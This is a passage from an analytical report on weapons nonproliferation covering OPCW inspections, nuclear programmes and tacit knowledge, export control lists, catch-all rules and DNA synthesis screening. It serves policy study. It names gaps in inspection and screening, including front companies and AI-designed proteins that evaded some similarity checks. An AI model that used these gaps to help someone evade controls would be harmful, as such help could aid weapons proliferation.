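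The workshop recommended that inspectors stay up to date on production methods so that they can recognise a process that does not belong in the plant they are visiting. This response is modest but probably proportionate, since there is little evidence that anyone has used flow equipment to make a weapon.

### Inspections and industry reporting

Because chemicals are so widely available, governments have come to depend more on knowing what factories do. Countries that belong to the convention must report their production and trade in listed chemicals and open many of their plants to inspection. At the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 sites. The table shows how often the OPCW visits them and the average gap between visits, calculated from the 2024 rate.

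| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Inspectors sensibly concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals, but an ordinary organic chemicals plant is inspected only about once in a generation. The number of OPCW industry inspections has also fallen, from 241 a year between 2015 and 2019 to 200 in 2024, after dropping much further during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2024 inspectors found no serious grounds for doubt about any plant, though 11 inspections raised matters that needed further attention. They took samples during only six of the 200 inspections.

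Inspections have shifted to Asia more slowly than production. In 2024 the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China, which has the world's largest chemical industry according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By then the OPCW had made at least 4,700 such inspections worldwide, so China had received about a tenth. This comparison is rough, because sales don't show how many plants a country has and China's industry was much smaller in the early years. But the convention also limits each country to 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and other ordinary plants, a cap that matters more as production concentrates in one country.

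Trade reports have weaknesses too. Sender and receiver are both supposed to declare transfers of listed chemicals, which lets the OPCW compare the two accounts. In the returns for 2023, 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals (70 per cent) did not match. Many of these mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as shipments that cross the end of the year or differences in national rules. Britain, for example, reports its national totals for these chemicals with no minimum quantity, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). If most mismatches are innocent, a real diversion would be hard to notice among them. The OPCW trains customs officers and national officials to reduce the mismatches.

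### Why so few countries have chemical weapons

The convention had 175 member countries at the end of 2005, according to an earlier OPCW annual report, and now has 193. This changes the problem the Australia Group faces, because almost every seller outside the group has still accepted a legal duty not to help anyone make chemical weapons. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to the few countries that have not joined. The convention's ban on chemical weapons also covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

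The record of stockpiles suggests that whether a country has chemical weapons depends more on its decision to have them than on its access to the chemical industry. Eighty countries have declared relevant chemical sites, but only eight have ever declared a stockpile. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared stocks, about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category. Fewer than eighty countries could make nerve agent, because owning a pesticide plant is not enough, but countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea plainly have the ability. Chemical weapons are therefore a stronger example than nuclear weapons of the gap Montgomery describes between the number of countries that could build a weapon and the number that do.

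Controls on precursors may not be the reason so few states have had chemical weapons. Most of the large stockpiles belonged to the United States and Russia, which needed no imports. Both gave up their weapons by treaty, after their armies had lost much of their interest in them. Supply-side controls mattered mainly to poorer states such as Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq still obtained most of what it wanted, and Syria kept part of its programme hidden even after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

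The count of eight also leaves out countries that have never declared anything. North Korea has not joined the convention, and outside observers widely believe it has a stockpile. It is one of the countries least affected by the spread of the civilian industry, because its government built its own chemical industry decades ago and trades little.

If the main restraint is political, it can weaken even when the technology stays the same. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) that the norm against using chemical weapons is under strain. He cites the repeated attacks in Syria, years of deadlock in the UN Security Council, and Dutch and German intelligence claims that Russia is using a widening range of chemicals in Ukraine. Russia belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has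 had a large chemical industry for generations, so tighter controls on precursors would do little to stop it.

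## Why old weapons technologies remain hard to master

Most countries that lack nuclear, chemical or biological weapons have never tried to make them. Libya, however, spent three decades and enormous sums on a nuclear programme before giving up in 2003 without coming close to a bomb. Several researchers have used interviews, archives and comparisons between programmes to explain why governments that wanted a nuclear weapon and could pay for one so often failed to build one. They give most weight to tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by practice, and to absorptive capacity, a country's ability to use what it acquires.

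### Seventeen nuclear projects

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans listed 17 countries whose leaders had firmly decided to build a nuclear bomb, leaving out those that had only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Switzerland. For each project he counted the years from the decision to the first successful test or, in a few cases, to the first usable weapon.

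| Projects begun | Number | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, although they should finish sooner if controls weaken with time. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling had expected that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry could, with government support, make a bomb without difficulty.

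The fall in the success rate is too large to attribute to chance. If chance alone had decided which ten of the 17 projects succeeded, the probability that all seven early ones did would have been only about 0.6%. The average of 17 years is less reliable because it comes from three cases. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, and without North Korea the average would be 11.5. Scholars also disagree about the dates. Hymans dates the start of Iraq's project to 1982, while others date it to the mid-1970s. He concedes that every such list is unreliable, but says the others show the same trend.

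He rejects several simpler explanations for why some projects were slow. Inexperience cannot be the reason, he argues, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain knew little about nuclear energy when they began, while most of the later countries had already run a research reactor for years. The choice between uranium and plutonium doesn't separate fast projects from slow ones, and neither does wavering by political leaders. Several French prime ministers tried to ignore the 1954 decision to build a bomb, and France still tested one in under six years.

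Hymans's own explanation is the quality of government. Most early projects were run by states whose officials followed professional rules. Since about 1970, most have been run by what he calls "neo-patrimonial" states, where officials depend on the ruler's favour and politics overrides technical judgement. Hibbs (2013), reviewing Hymans's book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, also thought management would probably decide whether a state got the bomb.

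This explanation is that the countries trying to build a bomb changed. By 1970 most countries with strong industry and orderly government had either built one or decided against it, so the later contenders were weaker on average. The table could look the same even if the bomb had become easier for every country to build, and it doesn't show how long a well-run state would need today. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, estimate that any well-industrialised country with the money and the will would need less than three years. Hymans thinks that estimates based only on technology cause needless alarm, and he links such estimates to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

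### What the drawings leave out

A good administration helps because much of the knowledge a weapons programme needs is not written down. The best-known study of this is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; later version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all American, about unclassified matters, and compared the answers with histories of the first bomb and later programmes.

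The first atomic bomb was much harder to build than physicists had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner is said to have advised Edward Teller not to join the new Los Alamos laboratory, because designing the weapon would be easy once the fissile material was available. The first staffing plan, from 1942, allowed for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

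Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best computer models only approximate what a weapon does. They relied on judgement, which younger staff learned by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their own designs tested. Many of the designers had an interest in saying so because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that designers who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of this tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious weakness of this evidence is that most of the interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons, and a crude bomb may need less judgement.

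*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, gives an American example of the limits of written knowledge. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its staff had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, partly because they were trying new designs. Dennis also reports that the American laboratories took about ten years to turn a gifted astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that they had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

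Countries that obtained another country's bomb plans still had to learn how to use them. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original American project, because it had to create a whole nuclear industry. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the design of a successfully tested bomb, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

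The histories cannot show how much of the time was spent acquiring skill. Nearly every programme made its bomb material and designed its weapon at the same time, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to give a figure for that reason. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". He thinks it will rarely stop a determined government, but it makes early failures more frequent and the whole effort longer and more expensive.

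### Whether the skill can be lost

When experts retire without training successors, their skill is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore concluded that if all countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A government that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work, even with complete records, and other countries might notice before it finished. In the threshold model, the score that a basic weapon requires would rise again without any new control.

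They qualified the idea heavily. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not, and that knowledge alone would save years of doubt and wasted effort. The nuclear power industry would keep many of the relevant skills in use. A group content with a crude weapon might also need much less skill than past programmes, which all had larger ambitions. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

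No country has tested whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented, but a three-year pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958 suggests that weapons designers' judgement can fade quickly. Some senior staff left, and interviewees recalled that the younger ones came to trust their computer programs completely. After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

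### Iraq and Libya from the inside

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer spent about a decade studying the failed nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya through archives and interviews with scientists, military officers and former officials. Her book *Unclear Physics* (2016) takes its title from a joke among Iraqi nuclear scientists, who did not always know what their leaders wanted from them. She summarises her findings in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks) and *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016).

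Libya is the clearest case of a country that lacked the capacity to absorb weapons technology. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, and the country trained too few scientists to staff a nuclear programme. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 when Egypt and Libya were in conflict. Some staff stayed away because of the commute, and others because they had taken second jobs to supplement their low pay. Managers could hardly dismiss people they could not replace. Some expensive equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it, while other equipment stayed in its boxes because technicians feared that the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the research reactor. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s but produced nothing.

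Iraq had far more trained people, and its problems were political. Saddam Hussein had divided the state into competing agencies, and the nuclear scientists spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 the programme's leaders promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but no one would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran it, and Saddam put him in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but he never did.

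Hymans also studied Iraq, and contrasted it with China in an interview, Keck's *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (2012). Mao was a tyrant too, but the Communist Party was a real institution that could sometimes restrain him, and China's nuclear scientists were fairly safe from politics until the mid-1960s and performed very well. During the Cultural Revolution politics came first, and the nuclear programme quickly deteriorated. By Hymans's account, it took about a decade after Mao's death to recover. The comparison between the two periods in China is persuasive because the country stayed the same while the treatment of its scientists changed. However, China already had the bomb when performance fell, so the decline shows how politics can damage an established programme, which Iraq never had.

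Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how badly Iraq did, and why. Hymans calls the project a "debacle". Braut-Hegghammer thinks that the reorganisation under Kamil had begun to work, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. Iraq would then have taken about 13 years, and four of the ten projects in Hymans's later group would have succeeded. Hymans describes leaders whose interference divides scientists and frightens them into faking progress. Braut-Hegghammer found that the scientists mostly managed themselves, hid their failures and kept to the methods they preferred even when these did not work. In her account, Saddam suspected that he was not being told everything but had no officials capable of checking.

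The disagreement affects how strict export controls need to be. Other countries can be relaxed about exports to dictators if dictators ruin their own programmes whatever they can buy, but not if a badly run programme can recover after one reorganisation.

### When foreign help costs time

Buying foreign equipment or designs often doesn't spare a country years of learning. Montgomery, whose four stages of spread allow for failure after a country has gained access to a technology, explains why. A design depends on conditions in the place it came from, such as a nearby factory that can work aluminium precisely or engineers who know why the designers chose a material. A country without these can neither make the parts itself nor tell which instructions it can safely change. It continues to depend on the seller for parts and advice, and it may put off developing a better design of its own. The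 customers of A. Q. Khan, who sold stolen centrifuge designs, had all of these problems.

Hymans agrees that poorly run programmes gain little, but he doesn't think foreign help is useless. The wartime American project depended heavily on foreign scientists and was exceptionally well managed. He says analysts wrongly assume that if even the United States gained so much, weaker countries must gain more. Foreign help can also make scientists reluctant to build a bomb. Yugoslavia's nuclear scientists valued the contacts they had made abroad through Atoms for Peace, a Western effort to share civilian nuclear technology. They feared that exposure of a weapons project would cut them off from these colleagues, and their reluctance was a main reason President Tito's project failed.

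South Africa complicates Hymans's argument. He calls its nuclear weapons project the only truly efficient one begun after 1970. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that foreign cooperation on nuclear power had made South Africa's engineers and technicians more competent, although it did not directly aid the weapons project. So foreign help that trained people in civilian work may have done more for a bomb than the designs and parts that other countries bought, and export licences for machines would not have covered that training.

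Iraq is another exception. Saddam had forbidden the programme to seek sensitive help abroad, and Braut-Hegghammer lists Kamil's decision to ignore that rule among the steps that preceded the programme's progress in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq's foreign purchases as a test of whether bought equipment can replace skill. Iraq had ample money, computers, a good collection of published research and suppliers in at least seven industrial countries, although other governments intercepted some of its purchases. It still had to develop much of the technology itself, and the inspectors who dismantled the programme after 1991 identified a shortage of skilled staff as its main weakness. The purchases may have helped a great deal without being enough.

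A government can also try to hire someone who already has the skill. Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report suggesting that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. Unlike a drawing, an instructor can answer questions and spot mistakes. The United States had paid for programmes to keep such scientists from selling their knowledge, but they seem to have failed in this case.

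### Skill built into equipment

A task can come to require less skill over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory tended to have one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines and kits, and users now need training only on the machine. The same happened with particle accelerators. In the 1930s, laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early type, without hiring a student of its inventor. Companies now sell accelerators to industry.

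Companies can turn difficult techniques into products that are easy to use, which is a strong objection to any claim that tacit knowledge is a permanent barrier. The objection applies most to biology, where a large civilian market pays companies to do this. Jackson and colleagues' median of 12 to 13 years for a technique to reach people with little skill partly reflects how long that takes. The amateurs in Manchester who struggled with PCR show that a kit still leaves something to learn. But techniques are clearly getting easier, and a biological weapons programme could use the same products as any other laboratory.

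Nuclear weapons have no comparable market. Some of the work has still become easier, because computers now do calculations that took whole teams in the 1940s, and programs descended from those of the weapons laboratories are on sale. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a secret American trial, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, which is evidence that a credible design was never the hardest part to obtain. The trial did not test manufacturing, where most programmes got stuck.

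It is less clear whether a group that could buy the bomb material ready-made would succeed. In the 1970s the former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor argued that such a group could make a crude weapon with ordinary means. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis with colleagues, stressing that the work would require several kinds of specialist and people with practical experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out this easier route, since nobody is known to have tried it. They concluded that control over the material remains essential, which is a reason not to rely on the difficulty of acquiring skill instead. Researchers have since begun to test whether AI systems can stand in for an experienced colleague.

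### The 3D printing forecast

Many people thought 3D printing was the technology most likely to make manufacturing skill unnecessary. In September 2015 the Washington Post's political science blog ran an article whose headline said that people could already print guns at home and added, "Next it will be nuclear weapons. Really." Such warnings were based on the idea that a digital file can cross borders unseen and that the printer does work that once required a trained machinist.

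By 2017 researchers had begun to check these claims. The German parliament's technology assessment office found that expectations of 3D printing were often highly exaggerated. Printing was slow, large parts were difficult to print, people still had to prepare and finish the parts by hand, and engineers knew less about how printed metal would behave than about metal shaped in the usual ways. Montgomery cites a study from the same year for his view that printing had not added to the risk. That study, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, looked at 3D printing and do-it-yourself communities, and its findings about hobbyists are weak evidence about a government with an industrial metal printer.

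The political scientist Tristan Volpe took the risk more seriously. According to Montgomery, Volpe argued in 2019 that 3D printing might make it easier to start a weapons program or speed up the usual routes to a weapon. He also saw ways for a country to reassure others, such as accepting close monitoring of its printers or staying dependent on foreign suppliers. The two had earlier suggested that an advanced country might gain more from showing that it had mastered the technology, and could build a bomb if it had to, than from building one.

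Montgomery argues against the forecast because printing demands skill and because printed centrifuges could still be detected. Printing produces less waste for inspectors to find, but a hall of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as a hall of ordinary ones. Because the skill and machinery are so hard to acquire, he thinks printing is more likely to help existing nuclear powers improve their arsenals than to create new nuclear powers. He still favours licensing exports of machines that can print large, complex parts.

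Montgomery cites no programme that has got closer to a nuclear weapon by 3D printing parts, so the prediction that nuclear weapons would come "next" after guns has held up poorly so far. The more modest claim, that printing could help a competent government make some parts with less outside help, remains unsettled in 2026. Metal printing has had nearly a decade to develop since the 2017 study, and a government that had succeeded in printing such parts would have good reason to keep it secret.

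### Little desire or great difficulty

There have been only seventeen firm attempts to build a nuclear bomb in about seventy years, which may reflect how few governments wanted one more than how hard one is to make. Hymans accepts this for most countries. In an earlier book, he argued that there are fewer than ten nuclear powers mainly because most leaders shy away from the decision to build a bomb, although many more countries have long had the basic industry. His later figures instead describe what happened to the governments that did decide to build one.

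Even in Iraq and Libya, it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from technical difficulty and how much from a lack of desire. Braut-Hegghammer found that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made nuclear weapons his main priority. Wars with neighbours and threats to their own rule came first, and their commitment rose and fell. According to a report on one of her talks by VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, she considers this the main reason both programmes failed, and weak state institutions the other crucial factor. A leader who badly wants a bomb might tolerate the independent institutions needed to build it, so weak motivation may partly explain why the institutions were weak. Iran's long delay is also hard to explain, because poor designs and sabotage caused some of it, but a choice to stop short of a bomb may have caused some too.

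North Korea is the hardest case for the organisational view. Personal rule is as strong there as anywhere, and in 2012 Hymans told Keck that the ruling family's management style had greatly slowed the country's progress. He thought it imprudent to assume that North Korea had a significant stock of highly enriched uranium until it proved that it did. But the country was probably already making its own centrifuge parts, and its officials had shown Siegfried Hecker a hall of centrifuges in 2010. Bad management may have delayed North Korea by many years without stopping it.

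Hymans worries more about Japan and South Korea. He told Keck that both have the capacity to build a bomb, so whether they do really is a question of political intention, and that in this sense they are more dangerous than the countries people usually worry about. For these two, he puts more trust in domestic obstacles. Any Japanese prime minister who wanted a bomb would need the agreement of many officials and institutions that could block it, and Hymans urged the United States to use its nuclear cooperation talks with South Korea to strengthen similar checks there.

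## How control lists go out of date and what replaces them

Officials cannot license skill directly, so supply-side controls work mostly through control lists of the goods, software and technical information that need an export licence. Because governments publish each new edition, old lists show what officials thought worth restricting at a given date and how long they took to notice changes.

### What an entry looks like

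Most entries name an item and set a technical threshold, below which the item can usually be exported without a licence. The European Union's entries on computer chips are a clear example, although they mainly concern other kinds of weapon. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the list covers chips that score at least 6,000 on an index of peak computing power. The 2026 edition adds chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000, but only if they also reach a minimum score per square millimetre and their makers designed them for data centres.

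Governments set a threshold to separate what a weapons programme needs from what ordinary industry buys. As ordinary products improve, they may pass the threshold, and officials then spend their time licensing goods that any factory uses. The EU's 2026 update relaxed several thresholds for industrial goods while it tightened the rules on chips. An entry also goes out of date when someone finds a way to do the same job with items that no list mentions. This is harder to fix, because officials don't receive licence applications that would alert them to the gap.

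Some entries depend on other documents that go out of date. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines high-containment laboratories by the third edition of a World Health Organization manual, published in 2004. An older version of the list, which the National Academies reprinted, used the 1983 edition. The fourth edition, published in 2020, moved away from the numbered containment levels that the entry uses, so the group cannot update the entry just by citing the new edition.

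Four groups of supplier countries, known as the export control regimes, agree on the main lists. Besides the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, they are the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. All four work by consensus, so any member can block a change. Brockmann writes that in the Australia Group, a standing group of technical experts discusses new technologies, and licensing and policy officials then consider changes to the lists. Between meetings, the Australia Group sometimes uses a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline.

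Each country must then change its own rules. The Australia Group's decisions of June 2003 became American law in March 2004, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2004). Decisions the regimes made in 2024 became EU law in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

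Outsiders often complain that the regimes list new technologies too late, but Brockmann thinks early listing is inherently difficult. While a technology is still changing quickly, nobody knows which technical feature to base a threshold on. Governments may also disagree about the risk, or fear losing business to countries that don't control the technology.

### Two entries since 1974

The table tracks two control-list entries, a nuclear one for uranium enrichment equipment and a biological one for fermenters. Fermenters are vessels for growing microbes or cells, and companies use them to make beer, vaccines and enzymes.

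| Date | Entry | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Enrichment | The Zangger Committee lists equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes, in one general line |
| 1984 | Enrichment | The committee adds detail on gas centrifuges |
| 1990 | Enrichment | The committee adds detail on gaseous diffusion |
| 1992 | Enrichment | The Nuclear Suppliers Group updates its 1978 list to match the committee's more detailed one |
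| 1994 | Enrichment | The committee adds detail on laser, electromagnetic and other methods |
| Before 2002 | Fermenters | The Australia Group's entry covers larger vessels for "pathogenic" microbes, viruses or toxins |
| 2002 | Fermenters | The group lowers the threshold from 100 litres to 20 |
| 2025 | Fermenters | The entry covers vessels for micro-organisms in general, still from 20 litres |

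The general entry from 1974 already covered any machine built for enrichment. Later revisions mostly described these machines and their parts in detail, because a licensing officer has to recognise a part on an order form. The detail on centrifuges came nine years after A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with the designs, and the detail on gaseous diffusion came 45 years after the Oak Ridge plant started up.

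A control list can miss an old method that everyone else has given up. The 1994 revision came after inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had invested heavily in electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. Few specialists had expected anyone to revive it.

Small fermenters were becoming more common, which is usually a reason to relax a control, but the Australia Group tightened the fermenter threshold because its members' concerns had changed. An official told the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, that the lists had been designed to keep militarily useful material from states, and that the group now wanted to pay more attention to terrorists, who need less of it. At the same meeting, the group raised the number of controlled toxins from 11 to 19 and introduced its first controls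 on intangible transfers.

The lower threshold covers more of the equipment that universities and small companies use every day. Dropping the word "pathogenic" widened the entry again, but this was mostly a correction, since a vessel that can grow a harmless microbe can often grow a harmful one. The current entry also includes disposable fermenters, which hold the culture in a plastic bag instead of a steel tank. The 20-litre threshold has stayed in place for more than two decades, while the biotechnology industry has become much larger.

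### The dual-use list after Iraq

The nuclear control lists of the 1970s and 1980s covered only equipment made specially for nuclear use. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account in the IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005), much of Iraq's effort went into buying ordinary industrial items that the lists did not cover and using them to build the listed equipment at home. The Zangger Committee could not list these items, because an item with civilian uses does not count as specially made for nuclear work.

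Governments had seen part of the problem before the Iraqi discoveries. In 1990 a conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recommended that countries coordinate their controls on relevant items that the treaty's wording did not cover. In March 1991 the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in The Hague for the first time in twelve years and set up a working group on dual-use exports, according to a summary of the British file *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023). Inspectors began to uncover the full extent of Iraq's programme only later that year, which the group says gave this work "major impetus".

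By July 1992 the group's 27 members had agreed on a dual-use list and intended to bring it into effect by the end of the year, according to a British government statement in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the list at some 65 items. The members went from a first meeting to an agreed list in under a year and a half, which is quick for a consensus body and was probably due in large part to the shock of Iraq.

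A dual-use list covers goods that a list of nuclear equipment misses, but it needs more upkeep. Only the nuclear industry wants better centrifuge parts, whereas car makers, aircraft makers and many others keep asking for better machine tools. Civilian demand therefore moves ordinary products towards the list's thresholds even when nobody is trying to make a weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group finished a full review of both its lists in 2013, twenty-one years after the dual-use list appeared.

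### Catch-all controls

Even a perfectly maintained list leaves out items just below its thresholds. At a 2004 meeting in Göteborg, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a catch-all control that lets governments stop such items when they suspect a weapons use. The meeting also discussed the Khan network and its deliveries to Libya. In 1994, the members had agreed on a related principle that a supplier should approve a sale only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer's country had signed the relevant treaties.

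A catch-all control depends on what the exporter or the government knows about the buyer, not on a technical threshold that industry can outgrow. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) describes how illicit buyers use front companies and falsified documents to make a sale look innocent. An exporter deceived in this way has no reason to apply for a licence, and the control has no effect until an intelligence agency or another supplier warns of the problem.

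Catch-all rules place much of the burden on exporters. With a list, a company can check its product once and know whether it is controlled, but under a catch-all rule it must judge each doubtful customer, and two governments may judge the same sale differently. The burden is hard to measure because most checks end with an ordinary shipment. Large companies have compliance departments to do this work, but a small laboratory supplier may not. Cautious firms may also turn away honest buyers in countries with a poor reputation, which adds to the long-standing complaint that export controls hold back development.

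Despite these drawbacks, many Australia Group members prefer catch-all controls to listing new technologies early, according to Brockmann. They also visit and advise the companies and researchers involved. This approach is sensible while a technology is young and few people work on it, because officials can get to know them. It gets harder once there are hundreds of suppliers.

### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

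Under the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose, so a laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks cannot justify holding tonnes of nerve agent. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test and no list of banned organisms.

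The criterion covers a new chemical from the moment someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if no government foresaw it. It also covers old chemicals with huge civilian markets when they are used as weapons. Chlorine is in none of the convention's schedules, yet Syrian government forces broke the ban when they used it as a weapon.

But inspectors cannot observe intent, and customs officers have only minutes to look at a shipment. Declarations and routine inspections therefore rely on the schedules, so the system for checking compliance can go out of date even though the ban itself can't.

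The first change to the schedules followed a poisoning in England. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but Novichoks were not in the schedules. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add them and some other nerve agents to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled group, from June 2020. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia.

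The change means that members must now declare any production of these agents, keep within strict quantity limits and accept inspection. A Russian chemist had made the Novichok programme public in 1992, so the schedules lagged behind public knowledge by 27 years. One reason for the reluctance to list the agents is that anyone can use a public schedule as a guide to which chemicals make effective weapons. The delay was less serious than it would have been for an ordinary export list, because the general purpose criterion already prohibited the agents as weapons.

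### Judging DNA by what it does

The same problem arises in synthesis screening. The simplest check compares the DNA a customer orders with the DNA of organisms on a control list and flags close matches. The method is quick, and two suppliers using the same list should mostly agree. However, dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so some matches are false alarms. A harmful gene from an unlisted organism may also pass.

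A function-based definition covers anything that can do a given thing, regardless of its name or form. For DNA, the test is whether a sequence would, for example, produce a toxin or help a microbe cause disease, rather than which organism it came from. The general purpose criterion, by contrast, depends on what the user intends. A vaccine laboratory may order a sequence with a harmful function for a lawful purpose, so the supplier still has to check the customer.

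The Australia Group's pathogen lists already combine the two approaches. They name organisms and also cover some genetic material from those organisms, based on the hazard it poses.

The case for judging function has become stronger. In 2025 researchers found that AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins could pass some similarity checks because their sequences no longer closely resembled the originals. Makers of the screening software quickly issued updates that caught most of them, but new design methods may require further updates.

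Function is much harder to judge than similarity. Biologists know the function of only some genes, and a gene's effect can depend on the organism that carries it. A supplier handling many small orders needs an answer within minutes, and under a vague rule its staff would either send routine orders to an expert or approve doubtful ones. A detailed public catalogue of harmful functions would raise the same worry as the chemical schedules. Function-based checks are therefore more likely to supplement lists of organisms than to replace them. Benchtop synthesizers need the same rules built into the machine, because no member of staff reviews the order.

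### Deadlock since 2022

Changing the lists became harder after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used its veto to block new entries to the lists of the three regimes it belongs to. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, call this arguably the regimes' most significant problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals, including controls on quantum computers, semiconductor technology and 3D printing.

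American participation has weakened too. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. Both the United States and China have also used export controls as bargaining tools in trade disputes. Bromley and Maletta fear that this will reduce trust in controls meant to keep weapons from spreading.

Countries have responded by acting alone or in smaller groups. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists for some new technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The lists can differ in wording and coverage, so an item that needs a licence in one country may not need one in a neighbouring country.

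The European Commission then found a way to restore a common list. EU law allows it to add only items that reflect the member states' international commitments, and Russia could block new commitments in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In May 2025 the member states confirmed commitments of their own on the blocked items, and the 2025 update put these items into a separate series of EU entries. A second group followed in 2026. Norway, which is outside the EU, normally copies the EU list into its own rules and was expected to do so again, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

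It is less clear how far the deadlock has weakened controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the blocked items these sources name concern computing. The exception is 3D printing, for which Montgomery favours export licences. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the regimes still made incremental changes to their lists in 2025, and the EU's 2026 update includes Nuclear Suppliers Group decisions from that year. So the nuclear list is still being updated, although a veto may have blocked items that nobody has named in public.

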